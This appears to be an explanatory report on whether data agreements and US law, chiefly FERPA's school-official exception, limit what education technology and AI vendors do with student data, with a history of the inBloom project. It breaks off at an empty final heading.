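# Can data agreements limit what education technology and AI vendors do with student data?

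## How student data reaches vendors and who can enforce the terms

Schools and universities in the United States run much of their teaching, grading and record-keeping on software owned by outside companies, and a growing share of that software includes generative AI. The software needs student records to work, so schools share them in return for promises about what the company may do with them, whom it may pass them to and when it must delete them. Companies make these promises in contracts, public privacy notices and voluntary pledges.

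The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) limits how schools that take federal education money disclose student records. It ordinarily requires a parent's written consent, but its school-official exception lets a school share records without consent with a company that does work the school would otherwise do itself, provided the school keeps direct control over how the company uses the records. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. Most states now also have student privacy statutes that put duties directly on companies, typically including a ban on selling student data.

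### From the classroom to the vendor

Suppose a teacher assigns an eleven-year-old an essay in MagicSchool, an AI platform for schools. The child joins with a first and last name, or through the district's login system, which also passes on an email address, grade level and school ID. According to MagicSchool's *Notice of Magic School’s Practices Relating to Children’s Online Privacy*, the company collects the child's prompts and written responses. It may also record the device's IP address, the pages the child visits and the time of day.

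The essay is an education record. The U.S. Department of Education's *What is an education record?* defines the term as any record that directly relates to a student and that a school, or a party acting for the school, maintains. Student Privacy Compass' *The EdTech Service Provider's Guide to Student Privacy* (2025), which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, wrote for companies, lists submitted work, login records and usage logs among the common examples. If the same child pastes the same essay into a consumer chatbot at home, the chatbot company's copy is probably not an education record, because the company is not acting for a school. FERPA then does not apply to that copy.

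A careful district signs a service contract and attaches a data privacy agreement, which sets out what the vendor may do with student data. FERPA does not require a written agreement under the school-official exception, though Student Privacy Compass recommends one. With many other tools, a teacher opens an account and clicks "I accept", and the company's standard terms become the contract. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell say users usually click without thinking, and the Education Department, in guidance summarised by the law firm Hunton, warned schools that these "click-wrap" terms often leave no room for negotiation. Most districts also let only a few officials sign contracts, so a teacher's click may not produce terms that anyone can enforce.

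MagicSchool promises to tell schools in advance about material changes to its notice, and treats a school's continued use after the effective date as acceptance on behalf of its users. It also says that a changed notice does not limit any rights a school has under an agreement. A district with a signed agreement can therefore keep the old terms, while a school that relies on the notice alone has little basis for doing so.

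### From the vendor to the AI company

MagicSchool sends text to AI companies' large language models instead of running its own. It does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's. Those AI companies are subprocessors, meaning firms that the vendor hires and that also handle the data. MagicSchool's signed addendum with one district includes a list of its subprocessors, and the district consents to the list as a whole.

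A contract between the vendor and the AI company governs this step. The district is not a party to it and may never see it. MagicSchool accepts responsibility for how its subprocessors handle student information, so a district with a complaint about an AI company normally takes it to MagicSchool.

Student data can pass through a long chain of companies. Brisk Teaching, another classroom AI vendor, names 22 companies in its *Data Subprocessors* list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. Ten of the 22 receive either content created through the service or every category of personal data except payment details. Some of the ten provide data storage, reporting or fault monitoring rather than AI. The AI companies also have their own subprocessors. OpenAI (2025) reserves the right to share samples of customer content that its models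 flag as breaking its rules with contractors who help review them. A violent scene in a student's short story could plausibly reach those contractors.

### Into logs and backups

Retention means how long a company keeps data, including copies in logs and backups. OpenAI keeps logs to detect abuse of its API, and these may contain prompts and responses. By default it keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Business customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the response once it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

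Even with OpenAI's approval, the promise covers only some API features. An ordinary chat request can qualify, but uploaded files, stored conversations and fine-tuning jobs do not, and they remain until someone deletes them. Whether OpenAI keeps a student's essay therefore depends partly on which feature the vendor's engineers used, a detail few data agreements are likely to cover.

MagicSchool's statements show how hard it can be for outsiders to find out how long AI providers keep student data. In *Your questions about MagicSchool AI data privacy, answered*, Tobin (2025), the company's chief technology officer, wrote that its AI providers must delete educator and student data immediately after processing, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI certify zero retention. The company's notice on children's data also promises zero retention. But its *Privacy policy* (2026), which covers teachers'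 individual accounts, allows AI providers to hold data for up to thirty days. The same policy describes a feature that reads students' Google Docs so that teachers can generate feedback on them. The statements may be consistent if MagicSchool has different arrangements for different accounts, or changed them between October 2025 and March 2026. A parent could not tell from these statements which rule applied to a particular essay.

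AI companies that supply models to vendors can also change how long data is kept. Anthropic has designated its most capable models, beginning with two it released in June 2026, as "Covered Models". According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default and does not ordinarily offer zero retention on any platform where these models are available. It is making temporary exceptions for eligible customers, and some products built on its models may extend these to their own clients. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this policy with OpenAI's test of a system meant to detect misuse without keeping the data. A school's vendor that moves to a newer model could lose the zero retention it advertised, with no change to the school's own contract.

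MagicSchool also keeps copies of student personal data. When a district's contract ends, it will delete or return the data within 60 days at the district's direction, and will certify the deletion in writing if asked. It gives no separate deadline for deleting backups.

### Into a training set

Training means using data to set or change the numerical weights that determine a model's output. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example on several thousand graded essays so that it marks more like a teacher. The vendor's promise to the school and the AI company's terms with the vendor apply to training on student data, as does a statute in some states. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in.

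In its policy for teachers, MagicSchool rules out using student data to train, fine-tune or improve AI models, without qualification. But its notice on children's data rules out training "for general, commercial, or non-educational purposes", which on its face leaves room for training with an educational purpose.

Most promises also don't cover de-identified data, which Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) defines, in typical terms, as data that cannot reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, to a particular person. MagicSchool may keep such data after a contract ends and use it to improve its product. A student data agreement that OpenAI signed in December 2025 exempts de-identified data from its ban on sharing (OpenAI, 2025).

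De-identifying test scores is fairly straightforward, but an essay about a grandmother's funeral or a move from another country may identify its writer even without a name. Student Privacy Compass lists work submitted online among a student's indirect identifiers. EssayGrader's *What Is “Grading Data” and How Is It Used?* shows the difficulty. The vendor anonymises student essays before sending them to OpenAI, and it also asks teachers to leave out legally protected personal information.

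California lawmakers addressed both points in Assembly Bill 1159, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), a legislative tracker entry, a company may not use identifiable student information to train generative AI. Before using de-identified data, it must let the school review its de-identification process, and it may not treat the data as de-identified if the school finds the process inadequate. Another subdivision, however, lets companies use information to develop and improve their own service. In January 2026, analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that companies could train generative AI only on de-identified data, while a separate analysis for the California Legislature mentions an exception for "limited educational purposes". A court may have to decide whether fine-tuning a grading model on identifiable essays counts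 as training or as improving the service.

### Who can act on a broken term

| Enforcer | Target | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School district | Vendor, under the contract | Demand deletion or compliance; end the contract; sue for damages |
| U.S. Department of Education | School, under FERPA | Require specific changes; withhold federal funds; bar a vendor from the affected districts for up to five years |
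| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Company, under COPPA or for deceiving customers | Fines; a consent order, meaning a settlement that binds the company to stated duties |
| State attorney general | Company, under COPPA or state student privacy statutes | Fines; settlements; court orders |
| Students and families | School or company, under state law | Damages, where state law allows the claim; none under FERPA |

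The last entry surprises many parents. It comes from a lawsuit against Gonzaga University, a private university in Washington State. In 1993 a certification specialist there overheard a student say that another student, who was training to be a teacher, had committed sexual misconduct. The specialist looked into it, contacted the state agency that licensed teachers and named the accused student. That student learned of this only months later, when the university said it would not provide the character affidavit that new teachers needed. The student sued, and a jury awarded $1,155,000, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation.

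In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected a student's FERPA claim. The student had sued under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue over the loss of rights that federal law gives them. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) held that FERPA gives students no such right. The Court reasoned that the provision instructs the Secretary of Education to deny funds to any school with a "policy or practice" of releasing records without consent, so it addresses a school's general conduct rather than a single disclosure about one student. The Court took the existence of a separate process for complaints to the Department as further evidence that Congress did not intend private lawsuits. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, added that FERPA's key terms are so broad that damages suits could produce inconsistent readings of them. Two justices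 dissented.

The remaining remedy is slow and applies to the school. A parent can file a complaint, and the Department can investigate and list the steps the school must take. It can cut off funds only if the school is not substantially complying and will not comply voluntarily. A district's use of an essay tool that leaks student data would reach that stage only in an extreme case.

The ruling did not address the student's tort and contract claims under Washington law, which accounted for the remaining $705,000 of the verdict. Families who sue over student data today rely on state law of this kind. Some states let only the attorney general enforce their student privacy statutes, as California has until now. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) reports a single public enforcement action there in a decade, though the group sponsored the bill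 and had reason to emphasize the lack of enforcement. Under AB 1159, students who have suffered actual harm can sue the company.

With so many documents and so few people able to enforce them, the strength of a data agreement comes down to four questions:

- **What did the promise cover?** An agreement may protect "student data" and leave out de-identified text, logs or whatever a subprocessor keeps.
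- **Who could see a breach?** Anthropic promises schools notice within 48 hours of learning of a security breach. That deadline does not apply if a company keeps or reuses data it already holds. To check for that, a district can ask for an audit, at its own expense and usually no more than once a year.
- **Who could act?** The person harmed, the party to the contract and the regulator with power over the company are often three different people.
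- **What could be undone?** A vendor can delete a stored essay and certify that it has done so. Once a company has trained a model on the essay, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse argues, "there is no getting it back."

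## The FERPA school-official exception and its enforcement record

Schools usually rely on the school-official exception when they give student records to a software company without asking parents. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Making EdTech Companies Liable Under FERPA*, schools at first used it to share records among their own teachers and staff. The U.S. Department of Education's amended regulations, *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), extended it to outside contractors. Neither the statute nor the regulations mention online software. The Department brought online services under the exception through guidance documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026).

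### What the exception requires

The conditions for contractors are in section 99.31(a)(1)(i)(B) of the U.S. Department of Education's *34 CFR Part 99*, the regulations that implement FERPA. A company may count as a school official only if:

1. it performs a service or function for which the school would otherwise use its own employees, such as tutoring or marking;
2. it is under the school's direct control in how it uses and maintains education records;
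3. it is subject to section 99.33(a), under which it may use identifiable information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it, and may not pass it to anyone else without consent.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* adds a fourth condition from elsewhere in the regulations. The company must meet the criteria for a school official with a "legitimate educational interest" that the school publishes in its annual notice to parents. If a district's notice describes school officials only as employees, the company fails this condition, whatever its contract says.

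Section 99.33(b) relaxes the ban on passing data on by allowing a school to let a vendor make further disclosures on the school's behalf, as long as each disclosure itself fits a FERPA exception. When a classroom chatbot sends an essay to the AI company that supplies its model, that company must also qualify under an exception, normally as another school official. The district's direct control then depends on the contract between the vendor and the AI company.

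The school-official exception also lacks some protections that FERPA imposes elsewhere. Schools can share records with organisations that conduct certain studies for them, but only under a written agreement that sets the study's purpose, scope and duration and requires the organisation to destroy the data afterwards. The school-official exception requires neither a written agreement nor destruction of the data. Schools must also keep a log of most disclosures, which parents may inspect. The log need not include disclosures to school officials, so parents have no right under FERPA to a list of the vendors that have received their child's essays.

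### What direct control means

The regulations do not define direct control, but in practice it means the power to give a company binding instructions. The U.S. Department of Education explains the term most fully in *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014). It says that a district can usually establish direct control through a signed contract, and that a provider's standard terms of service may be enough if they contain the necessary limits on access and use. It recommends written terms on data use, deletion and, where appropriate, security audits, but FERPA itself does not require a district to inspect anything.

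Terms that a provider can change without notice put that control in doubt, and the officials urged caution about them. In one of their examples, a teacher accepts a photo-sharing app's terms without reading them. The terms let the company use student information for purposes such as selling merchandise. The district discovers this, decides that the terms violate FERPA, blocks the app and starts negotiating for the company to delete the data it already has.

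Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke think many contracts fail to establish direct control. In their view, a clause saying that the provider "will comply with FERPA" is not enough. They think the contract should name the records involved, the purposes for which the provider may use them and the employees who may see them, and should let the school decide on any disclosure. The FTC used its own definition of direct control in its case against Edmodo, a classroom platform.

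The 2014 guidance also covers metadata, which is information about how a student used a product, such as how many times the student tried a question or how long the mouse hovered over an answer. Metadata linked to a student's protected records has the same protection as the records. Once a provider has removed all direct and indirect identifiers, it may use the metadata for its own purposes unless the contract forbids this. In the Department's example, a tutoring company collects keystrokes and success rates, removes anything identifying, including the school and most geographic details, and uses the data to develop new products.

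Federal agencies have not explained in their newer documents on AI how the exception applies to training. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still based its account of vendors mainly on the 2014 document and a 2020 one about virtual learning, and said only that AI tools "may raise novel issues" for student privacy. The Department's April 2026 priority on AI in education affects which projects win grants but is not a regulation, as Bailey (2026) notes in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*. In August the Department issued non-binding guidance on classroom technology. *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) lists the five questions the Department suggested schools ask about a product. They cover learning, timing, users and evidence, but not data.

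### An AI tutor under the exception

Suppose a district hires a company to provide an AI tutor that helps students with their essays. The contract lets the company use student data "to provide and improve the service" and does not mention de-identified data. The company then does five things.

(a) *The tutor answers a student.* The exception allows this. Tutoring is work that school staff would otherwise do, and the company is using the essay for the purpose the district shared it for.

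(b) *The company keeps logs for 30 days.* This is almost certainly allowed if the logs help run the tutor, for example by letting teachers review conversations or engineers trace faults. FERPA sets no time limit on what school officials keep. As long as a log identifies a student, it is an education record, so a parent can ask the school to see it. The school has up to 45 days to respond, and the company may have deleted the log by then. The regulations forbid schools from destroying records while a request to see them is pending, so the district would have to tell the company to suspend its automatic deletion.

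(c) *The company fine-tunes a model that only this district uses.* This is probably allowed, because the 2014 guidance lets a provider use individual students' data to personalise lessons for the district's own students, and fine-tuning for the same students is a reasonable extension. However, the model might repeat part of one student's essay to another student, who is not a school official. The company will also still have the model after deleting the essays, unless the contract requires it to delete both.

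(d) *The company trains a general model on identifiable essays.* The reading of the rules is disputed. Under the strict reading, which the Congressional Research Service applies to reuse in general, a provider may use records only to perform the function the school assigned to it. Training a model to sell to other customers would not qualify, because the model is the company's own product and a school would not otherwise have employees building one. A vendor's lawyer could cite the 2014 guidance, which lets a provider of email and document software use data "even in individually identifiable form" to improve its delivery of those applications. The lawyer could then argue that if the tutor runs on the general model, training that model improves the tutor.

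The strict view fits the guidance better. Officials gave spam filtering and usage monitoring as improvements, and in the same example they allowed the creation of new products only with de-identified data. Even a contract clause that expressly permitted the training might not make it lawful, because a school can direct only uses that FERPA allows. But guidance does not bind a court, and courts rarely interpret FERPA in enforcement cases. In *Logged In, Left Behind*, an essay for a law journal's website, Clarke (2026) asks Congress to ban vendors from training commercial AI models on student data, a request that makes most sense if the current rule leaves room for doubt.

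(e) *The company removes the names and then trains the general model.* Removing names is not enough to de-identify the records. Under the regulations, information remains identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could use it to identify the student with reasonable certainty. Anyone de-identifying records must also consider other available information and earlier releases. The regulations list handwriting and voiceprints as biometric records, so scans of handwritten essays and recordings of students talking to the tutor may remain identifiable even without names.

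If the company does remove everything identifying, the exception's limits no longer apply and, since the contract does not address the issue, FERPA does not stop the training. It is hard to decide whether the company has done so, and the regulations leave that "reasonable determination" to whoever holds the records, here the company that wants to use them. They do not require the company to show the school its method, but California's new law will require this for generative AI.

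### Sanctions and complaints

A parent who suspects a violation must complain to the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office within 180 days of the violation or of when the parent knew or should have known about it. The complaint must give specific facts, which is difficult for a parent who does not know which companies hold the records. The office can also open a case on its own initiative. In a letter to a complainant, the U.S. Department of Education (2015) described its enforcement process as cooperative and aimed at voluntary compliance.

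Besides cutting off funds, the Secretary of Education can seek a cease-and-desist order against a school that does not comply. The Justice Department can also sue. It won an injunction to stop Miami University, in Ohio, from releasing student records, and a federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2002.

The sanction aimed at vendors is the five-year bar in section 99.67. According to eCFR's *How does the Secretary enforce decisions?*, if the Department finds that an outside company improperly passed on identifiable records, the school they came from may not give that company access to such records for at least five years. The company can keep its other customers. The bar applies only to improper redisclosure and, under the separate exception for studies, to failure to destroy data. A tutoring company that trained its own general model on identifiable essays would probably be violating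 the limit on how it may use student records, but if the essays never left its servers, it is hard to see how the bar would apply. The bar also does not seem to cover a company that received essays under the school-official exception and kept them long after it had promised to delete them.

Clarke reports that, as of 2025, the Department had never imposed a financial penalty on an institution under FERPA. The Department also appears to have no public case in which it applied the five-year bar to an education technology company.

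The best-known case about vendors' terms involved Agora Cyber Charter School, an online public school in Pennsylvania that used courses from K12 Inc. K12's terms of use claimed broad rights over material that users posted, and a parent complained that families had to accept them. In a November 2017 letter to the school, the Department wrote that a school cannot make parents or students waive their FERPA rights as a condition of enrolment or instruction. The ruling is useful to parents because it means that a company's click-through terms cannot take away what FERPA guarantees. But the letter came years after the complaint, was addressed to the school, and imposed no penalty on K12.

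Delays of this kind were common. In November 2018 the Department's inspector general reported that the privacy office had a substantial backlog of unresolved FERPA complaints and lacked the controls to process them promptly. A 2026 federal notice summarised by PolicyRisk estimates 500 electronic complaints a year under FERPA and the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, a companion law on student surveys. That is a small number for a country with roughly 50 million public school students.

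### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Since March 2025 the Department has enforced FERPA much more actively, mainly over whether schools withhold records about students' gender identity from parents. In a letter that month, it told states that "gender plans" kept apart from a student's main file are still education records that parents may inspect. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) notified California's education department on January 28 that its investigation had found a violation. On February 11, California's department told schools that parents can see such plans, and the State of California (2026) sued the federal department.

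In April the Department found violations in four Kansas school districts. One of them, Topeka, signed an agreement in August. According to The Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, Topeka disputed the finding but said the agreement "preserves the federal funding" its students rely on. Two other Kansas districts refused to sign, and the Department said it would pursue them with the Justice Department, which could lead to a loss of funds. The Department took similar steps against districts in Maryland and Michigan in July, according to WCBM's *Education Department, DOJ target Md., Mich. schools over alleged FERPA violations* (2026). In November it opened investigations of five more districts, from Pennsylvania to Colorado, according to Gibbs's *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information* (2026).

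Under an arrangement set out in the U.S. Department of Education's *Student Privacy Protection Partnership*, the Justice Department now reviews FERPA complaints, investigates and recommends outcomes, while the Education Department makes the final decisions. The threat to withdraw funds, long dismissed as empty, has therefore become credible enough to change what a district does. So far the Education Department has used it mostly to get parents access to records, and the cases provide little evidence of what companies do with student data.

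The closest the U.S. Department of Education has come to that question is a dispute over voting research. The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that holds enrolment data for colleges, matched student records with voter files for a Tufts University study covering more than 1,000 institutions. It removed identifying details before sending the results to the researchers. On February 5, 2026, the Department warned college presidents that using the study's 2026 data could put them at risk of violating FERPA (U.S. Department of Education, 2026). The Department was investigating both Tufts and the Clearinghouse. It objected mainly to the matching, which appeared to combine basic directory details with protected information such as race and sex. It also doubted that the study fitted the research exception.

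Tufts sent a detailed reply on February 20, according to CIRCLE's *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE* (2026), and has maintained that the study complies. The College Fix's *Controversial college voting study partnership dissolved over FERPA privacy concerns* reports that in March the Clearinghouse told the universities it was ending the authorisation under which it supplied the data. A warning to schools had cut off a large flow of data within two months, even though the Department had called its analysis preliminary. The Department also did not treat de-identifying the data at the end of the process as a cure for what happened earlier. It could apply the same reasoning to essays that a vendor collects for tutoring and later strips of names to train a model, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

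Vendors are now at least on the Department's agenda. In its annual privacy letter of August 2026, the Department expressed concern about disclosures through third-party services and reminded districts that FERPA's limits on redisclosing data apply to contractors. It has also planned to revise the FERPA regulations. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) lists disclosures to vendors among the subjects of the revision and gives a date of September 2026.

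### Loophole or workable rule

Clarke calls the exception a structural deficiency because a school can make a commercial AI platform a school official through a contract clause, with little oversight afterward. Vendors can then use de-identified data freely, although researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in educational datasets. Clarke understates the legal standard for de-identification by describing it as removing a list of named identifiers, since the regulations also cover anything that could reasonably be linked to a student. The criticism of enforcement is stronger, because the Department has rarely examined vendors and its strongest sanctions fall on schools.

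The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* defends the exception as an ordinary rule about agents. It compares a school's vendor to a company that runs the website where a bank's customers check their balances. The think tank argues that the 2008 rule set firm limits and that the exception is sound "if implemented properly", but concedes that it is fair to ask whether schools impose proper contracts and controls.

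The text of the regulations supports the think tank's position on identifiable data. It strictly limits the purposes for which a vendor can use the data, and a district that writes this limit into a contract can enforce it under state law without waiting for federal action. But the exception does not require the protections that matter most for AI, such as a deletion date, a ban on training with de-identified essays and a right to audit. A district has to negotiate for those. The exception therefore works well for a large district with lawyers and bargaining power, but poorly for a teacher who accepts a vendor's standard terms online.

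Clarke wants Congress to hold vendors to the same obligations as schools and let the FTC enforce them. The Department could require better contracts through its planned rule, but after *Gonzaga v. Doe* only Congress could let families sue under FERPA.

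## inBloom, 2011 to 2014

inBloom was a non-profit organisation that offered to store student records for several US states in a single online system, from which learning apps and reporting tools could draw what they needed. It launched in February 2013 and announced its closure in April 2014. Its critics never showed that it had sold or lost a student's record, and it collapsed anyway.

inBloom began in 2011 as the Shared Learning Collaborative, a consortium of nine states. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation put in $83.3 million that year, and it and the Carnegie Corporation of New York eventually provided about $100 million. The nine states had more than 11 million students by January 2013, though many of the states planned only small pilots, according to *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017), a history of the project for the Data & Society Research Institute.

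### How the data would flow

Schools usually keep enrolment, grades, attendance and test scores in separate programs that do not exchange data. A district that buys a new product also has to pay someone to connect it to the others. inBloom's founders wanted states to keep copies of these records in one common format, so that an app built for one district would work in every district. They hoped this would also help small companies compete with the few publishers that dominated the school market.

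New York had the largest plan. It had won nearly $700 million in Race to the Top, a federal grant competition, and had promised in return to build an online portal for student records. Slentz (2013), in *Education Data Portal Update*, a memo to the Board of Regents, which oversees the State Education Department, set out the arrangement:

1. The Department would send inBloom records that it already collected, including parents' contact details, absences, suspensions, course results and state test scores.
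2. inBloom would store the records in encrypted form and help to control who could log in.
3. Each participating district would choose one of three companies to provide a dashboard, a set of web pages showing a student's record to teachers, parents and older students.
4. Districts could add records of their own and authorise other companies' apps to use them.

inBloom did not choose the apps. District or state administrators decided which companies could connect and what each could see, according to Hack Education (2013), a blog on education technology. Until a district hired them, developers had only invented records on which to test their products, as The Hechinger Report, an education news site, explained.

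Supporters such as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, therefore argued that districts had full control, but in New York this was only partly true. The state could also authorise a company, and every district that took Race to the Top money had to use the portal. Leonie Haimson, who ran the New York parents' group Class Size Matters and led the campaign against inBloom, testified to the State Assembly that the Department also planned to upload records from districts that had refused the money (Haimson, 2013, *The threat to student privacy and safety*).

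### What the agreement promised

The Department posted its service agreement with inBloom online. Slentz summarised the main terms for the Regents and attached a longer memo to schools by Ken Wagner, another Department official. Both wrote that inBloom would never sell student data and that outside companies could see only what they needed to carry out their contracts.

Wagner's memo set stricter limits on product development. inBloom could not use individual students' data to develop teaching tools, or let vendors do so, unless this was needed to provide the services New York had asked for or a district expressly authorised it for the district's own purposes. Dashboard companies could not use the data to market anything to schools or families. Officials wrote these terms before generative AI reached schools, but a company bound by them would struggle to justify training a general model on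 identifiable student essays. The terms did not clearly cover data with the identifying details removed.

The memos contain less detail about inBloom's subcontractors. inBloom stored the data on Amazon's servers, and Wireless Generation, which News Corporation had bought in 2010, built the software. Wagner wrote that inBloom's contractors had no ownership interest in what they built, but did not specify what they could do with any student records they handled. That mattered because the state comptroller had already refused, in August 2011, to approve a $27 million contract between New York and Wireless Generation, citing the investigations into News Corporation during its phone-hacking scandal in Britain. Four months later, the Regents agreed to share data with the Collaborative, which used the same company. According to Haimson, the new agreement bypassed the comptroller because no money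 changed hands at first.

inBloom wrote in its privacy policy that it "cannot guarantee the security of the information stored in inBloom". Any honest company could write that, since no online system is completely secure. It mattered more who would pay for a breach. Twelve New York City parents and guardians sued the Department in November 2013, claiming that the agreement had no protocol for a breach and made the state and the districts responsible for any loss of data, according to Courthouse News' *NY Schools Plan Called Threat to Privacy*.

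Officials gave several answers about when student data would be deleted. Slentz wrote that companies must destroy data once they no longer needed it to provide the service. In October 2013 the head of a regional school services agency on Long Island told state senators that he still could not find out how long inBloom would keep records, or whether it would delete disciplinary records after a student graduated. In December, after the parents had sued, Wagner said that inBloom would destroy a student's records at graduation, but the state archives would keep them for at least eight more years. He also said in an affidavit that inBloom would have to delete everything New York had given it if federal funding ended in September 2014. NYC Public School Parents' *Justice denied!* (2014), a post on the campaign's blog, reported both of Wagner's statements. Both are compatible with the memo, but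 parents learned the details only because some of them had gone to court.

inBloom's short statement of its rule on Social Security numbers also left out an exception. An inBloom representative told reporters that the organisation's policy was not to store them, according to EdSurge's *Where inBloom Wilted* (2014). But inBloom's published answers to common questions allowed storage if the state or district and inBloom agreed to it "on a case-by-case basis", as quoted in FunnyMonkey's *Additional Questions About How inBloom, Schools, Districts, and States Store Data*.

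Parents in New York could not opt out. Slentz wrote that the Department knew of no requirement to offer an opt-out for tools that directly support instruction. This was a reasonable reading of FERPA, since the school-official exception does not require consent. Jefferson County, in Colorado, said it would let parents keep their children out of the database and would not share disciplinary records. Illinois let districts decide whether to take part and barred them from sharing disciplinary or health data. Several New York superintendents thought their state's agreement let districts withdraw, and wrote to inBloom asking it to delete their students' data. According to Haimson, the Department rejected that reading.

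### From nine states to none

Haimson had criticised the project in print since 2011. In October 2012 Class Size Matters and its lawyers demanded to see New York's contract and called for public hearings. The Department replied that it had already made "significant efforts to inform the public". After Reuters reported on inBloom in March 2013, protests spread to other states. Opponents feared that companies would profit from children's records, that hackers would steal them, and that a suspension in third grade would follow a student for years.

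inBloom answered these fears badly. In April 2013 about 150 people attended a meeting for parents in Brooklyn, but nobody from inBloom or the Gates Foundation came. Iwan Streichenberger, its chief executive, later said that many state and local officials were "unequipped" to explain how long inBloom would keep data and who could see it, yet some of them had told inBloom to leave the discussion to them, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *InBloom CEO Recounts Uphill Fight to Win Over the Public*.

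Slentz told the Regents in April 2013 that all nine states had legal agreements with inBloom. Three of them never made concrete plans to use it, as Davis and Molnar (2014), in *New York Seeks an Alternative to inBloom*, found when they checked on each state for Education Week. Their account and that of Bulger and colleagues show how the coalition came apart:

| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| Louisiana | Withdrew its data in April 2013, after protests and conflicting reports about Social Security numbers |
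| Delaware, Georgia, Kentucky | Made clear in May 2013 that they would not share student data |
| North Carolina | Lost its only pilot district, Guilford County, in August 2013 |
| Colorado | Cut ties in November 2013, after Jefferson County withdrew |
| Massachusetts | Finished a pilot in the Everett schools and, by April 2014, had no plans to continue |
| Illinois | By April 2014, was considering inBloom's tools for its own database but would not share student data |
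| New York | Ended the relationship after legislators banned it in March 2014 |

Jefferson County had prepared more carefully than most. The district made explanatory videos, trained teachers and had some of them, including union officers, speak for the project before the school board. A handful of parents still organised against it. In November 2013 voters elected three new board members who opposed inBloom, and days later the existing board voted unanimously to withdraw. The state's education commissioner cut Colorado's ties with inBloom the following week. Student privacy was not the only issue in the election, which took place amid anger over a proposed statewide tax increase. The district's former chief information officer also said the Tea Party had used inBloom to take over the board.

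In their New York lawsuit, the parents relied on the Personal Privacy Protection Law, a 1984 state statute that limits what agencies can disclose but lets them share personal information with a contractor when their official duties require it. Justice Thomas Breslin dismissed the case in February 2014. *Judge Dismisses New York Parents' Lawsuit Against inBloom* (Herold, 2014) reports that he found the Department had a "reasonable basis" for the agreement. In a passage quoted by EdSurge (2014), he held that the Department did not need parents' permission because the statute allowed the disclosure.

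NYC Public School Parents called the reasoning circular because it let the Department decide for itself what was necessary. The blog also noted that the dashboards were late and might be in use for only four months of the school year before the funding ran out. That is a good argument against the plan, but the judge was deciding whether the Department had acted reasonably, which is an easier test to pass.

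By the end of 2013, about 40 districts had asked to leave the project, even though this meant losing their grant money. Bill de Blasio, elected mayor of New York City that autumn, had promised to stop the sharing of student data. The city's main teachers' union urged the state to end the contract, and 50 Democrats in the State Assembly asked it to withhold the data. In late March 2014, legislators added a clause to the state budget barring the Department from giving student data to outside companies to store or organise for dashboards and portals.

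In mid-April 2014, the director of a national association of school technology officials thought inBloom was unlikely to close soon because the foundations had invested so much in it. On April 21, inBloom announced its closure, according to *A Big Win for Student Privacy* (Golin, 2014). It blamed "generalized public concerns about data misuse" (quoted in EPIC, *Amid Privacy Backlash, Student Data Firm Dissolves*, 2014).

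### What became of the data

The budget law also required the deletion of data that companies already held. A Department spokesman said the agency had told inBloom to "securely delete the non-identifiable data that has been stored", and Davis and Molnar reported that inBloom's database no longer held the state's student information. Neither the spokesman nor the reporters mentioned an independent check of the deletion.

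Whether the records were "non-identifiable" was disputed. By October 2013 the state had uploaded records on about 90 percent of its 2.7 million students, without names. But Haimson told the Assembly that the Department's own lawyers had admitted in court that the records were otherwise identifiable, and that the state had refreshed them several times to help inBloom develop its infrastructure. If the lawyers did say so, the Department was wrong to call the data de-identified, because removing names is not enough to de-identify records under FERPA. The Department had also handed over the records of more than two million children before any dashboard was running.

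Conditions for the deletion were unusually favourable. A single customer ordered it, backed by a statute, and inBloom still had the staff to carry it out. The dashboards that would have given other companies access to the records were not yet working.

### The laws that followed

Paige Kowalski of the Data Quality Campaign, which promotes the use of data in schools, objected that New York's ban also stopped the state from hiring other companies to analyse student data. The state could still use its Boards of Cooperative Educational Services, public bodies that provide shared services to districts.

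Legislators put wider privacy rules into the same budget, and these became section 2-d of the state's Education Law. The section covers the New York State Education Department, districts, schools and the cooperative boards. It gives parents a bill of rights, which schools attach to their contracts with vendors. A copy in a contract with GoGuardian, which sells software for monitoring students' devices, bars selling a student's identifiable information or releasing it for any commercial purpose. The Department also has a contract appendix that lets vendors use the data only for the service they provide. Duties that inBloom had accepted in one agreement thus became the minimum for every vendor. The state later enforced the law against one vendor, Illuminate Education.

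Bulger and colleagues counted more than 400 student privacy bills that state legislators had introduced since 2013. Many never became law, so the count is a better measure of concern than of legal protection. In September 2014, California approved its Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, which puts duties directly on companies. The industry responded with a voluntary pledge in the same period.

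### How good the terms were

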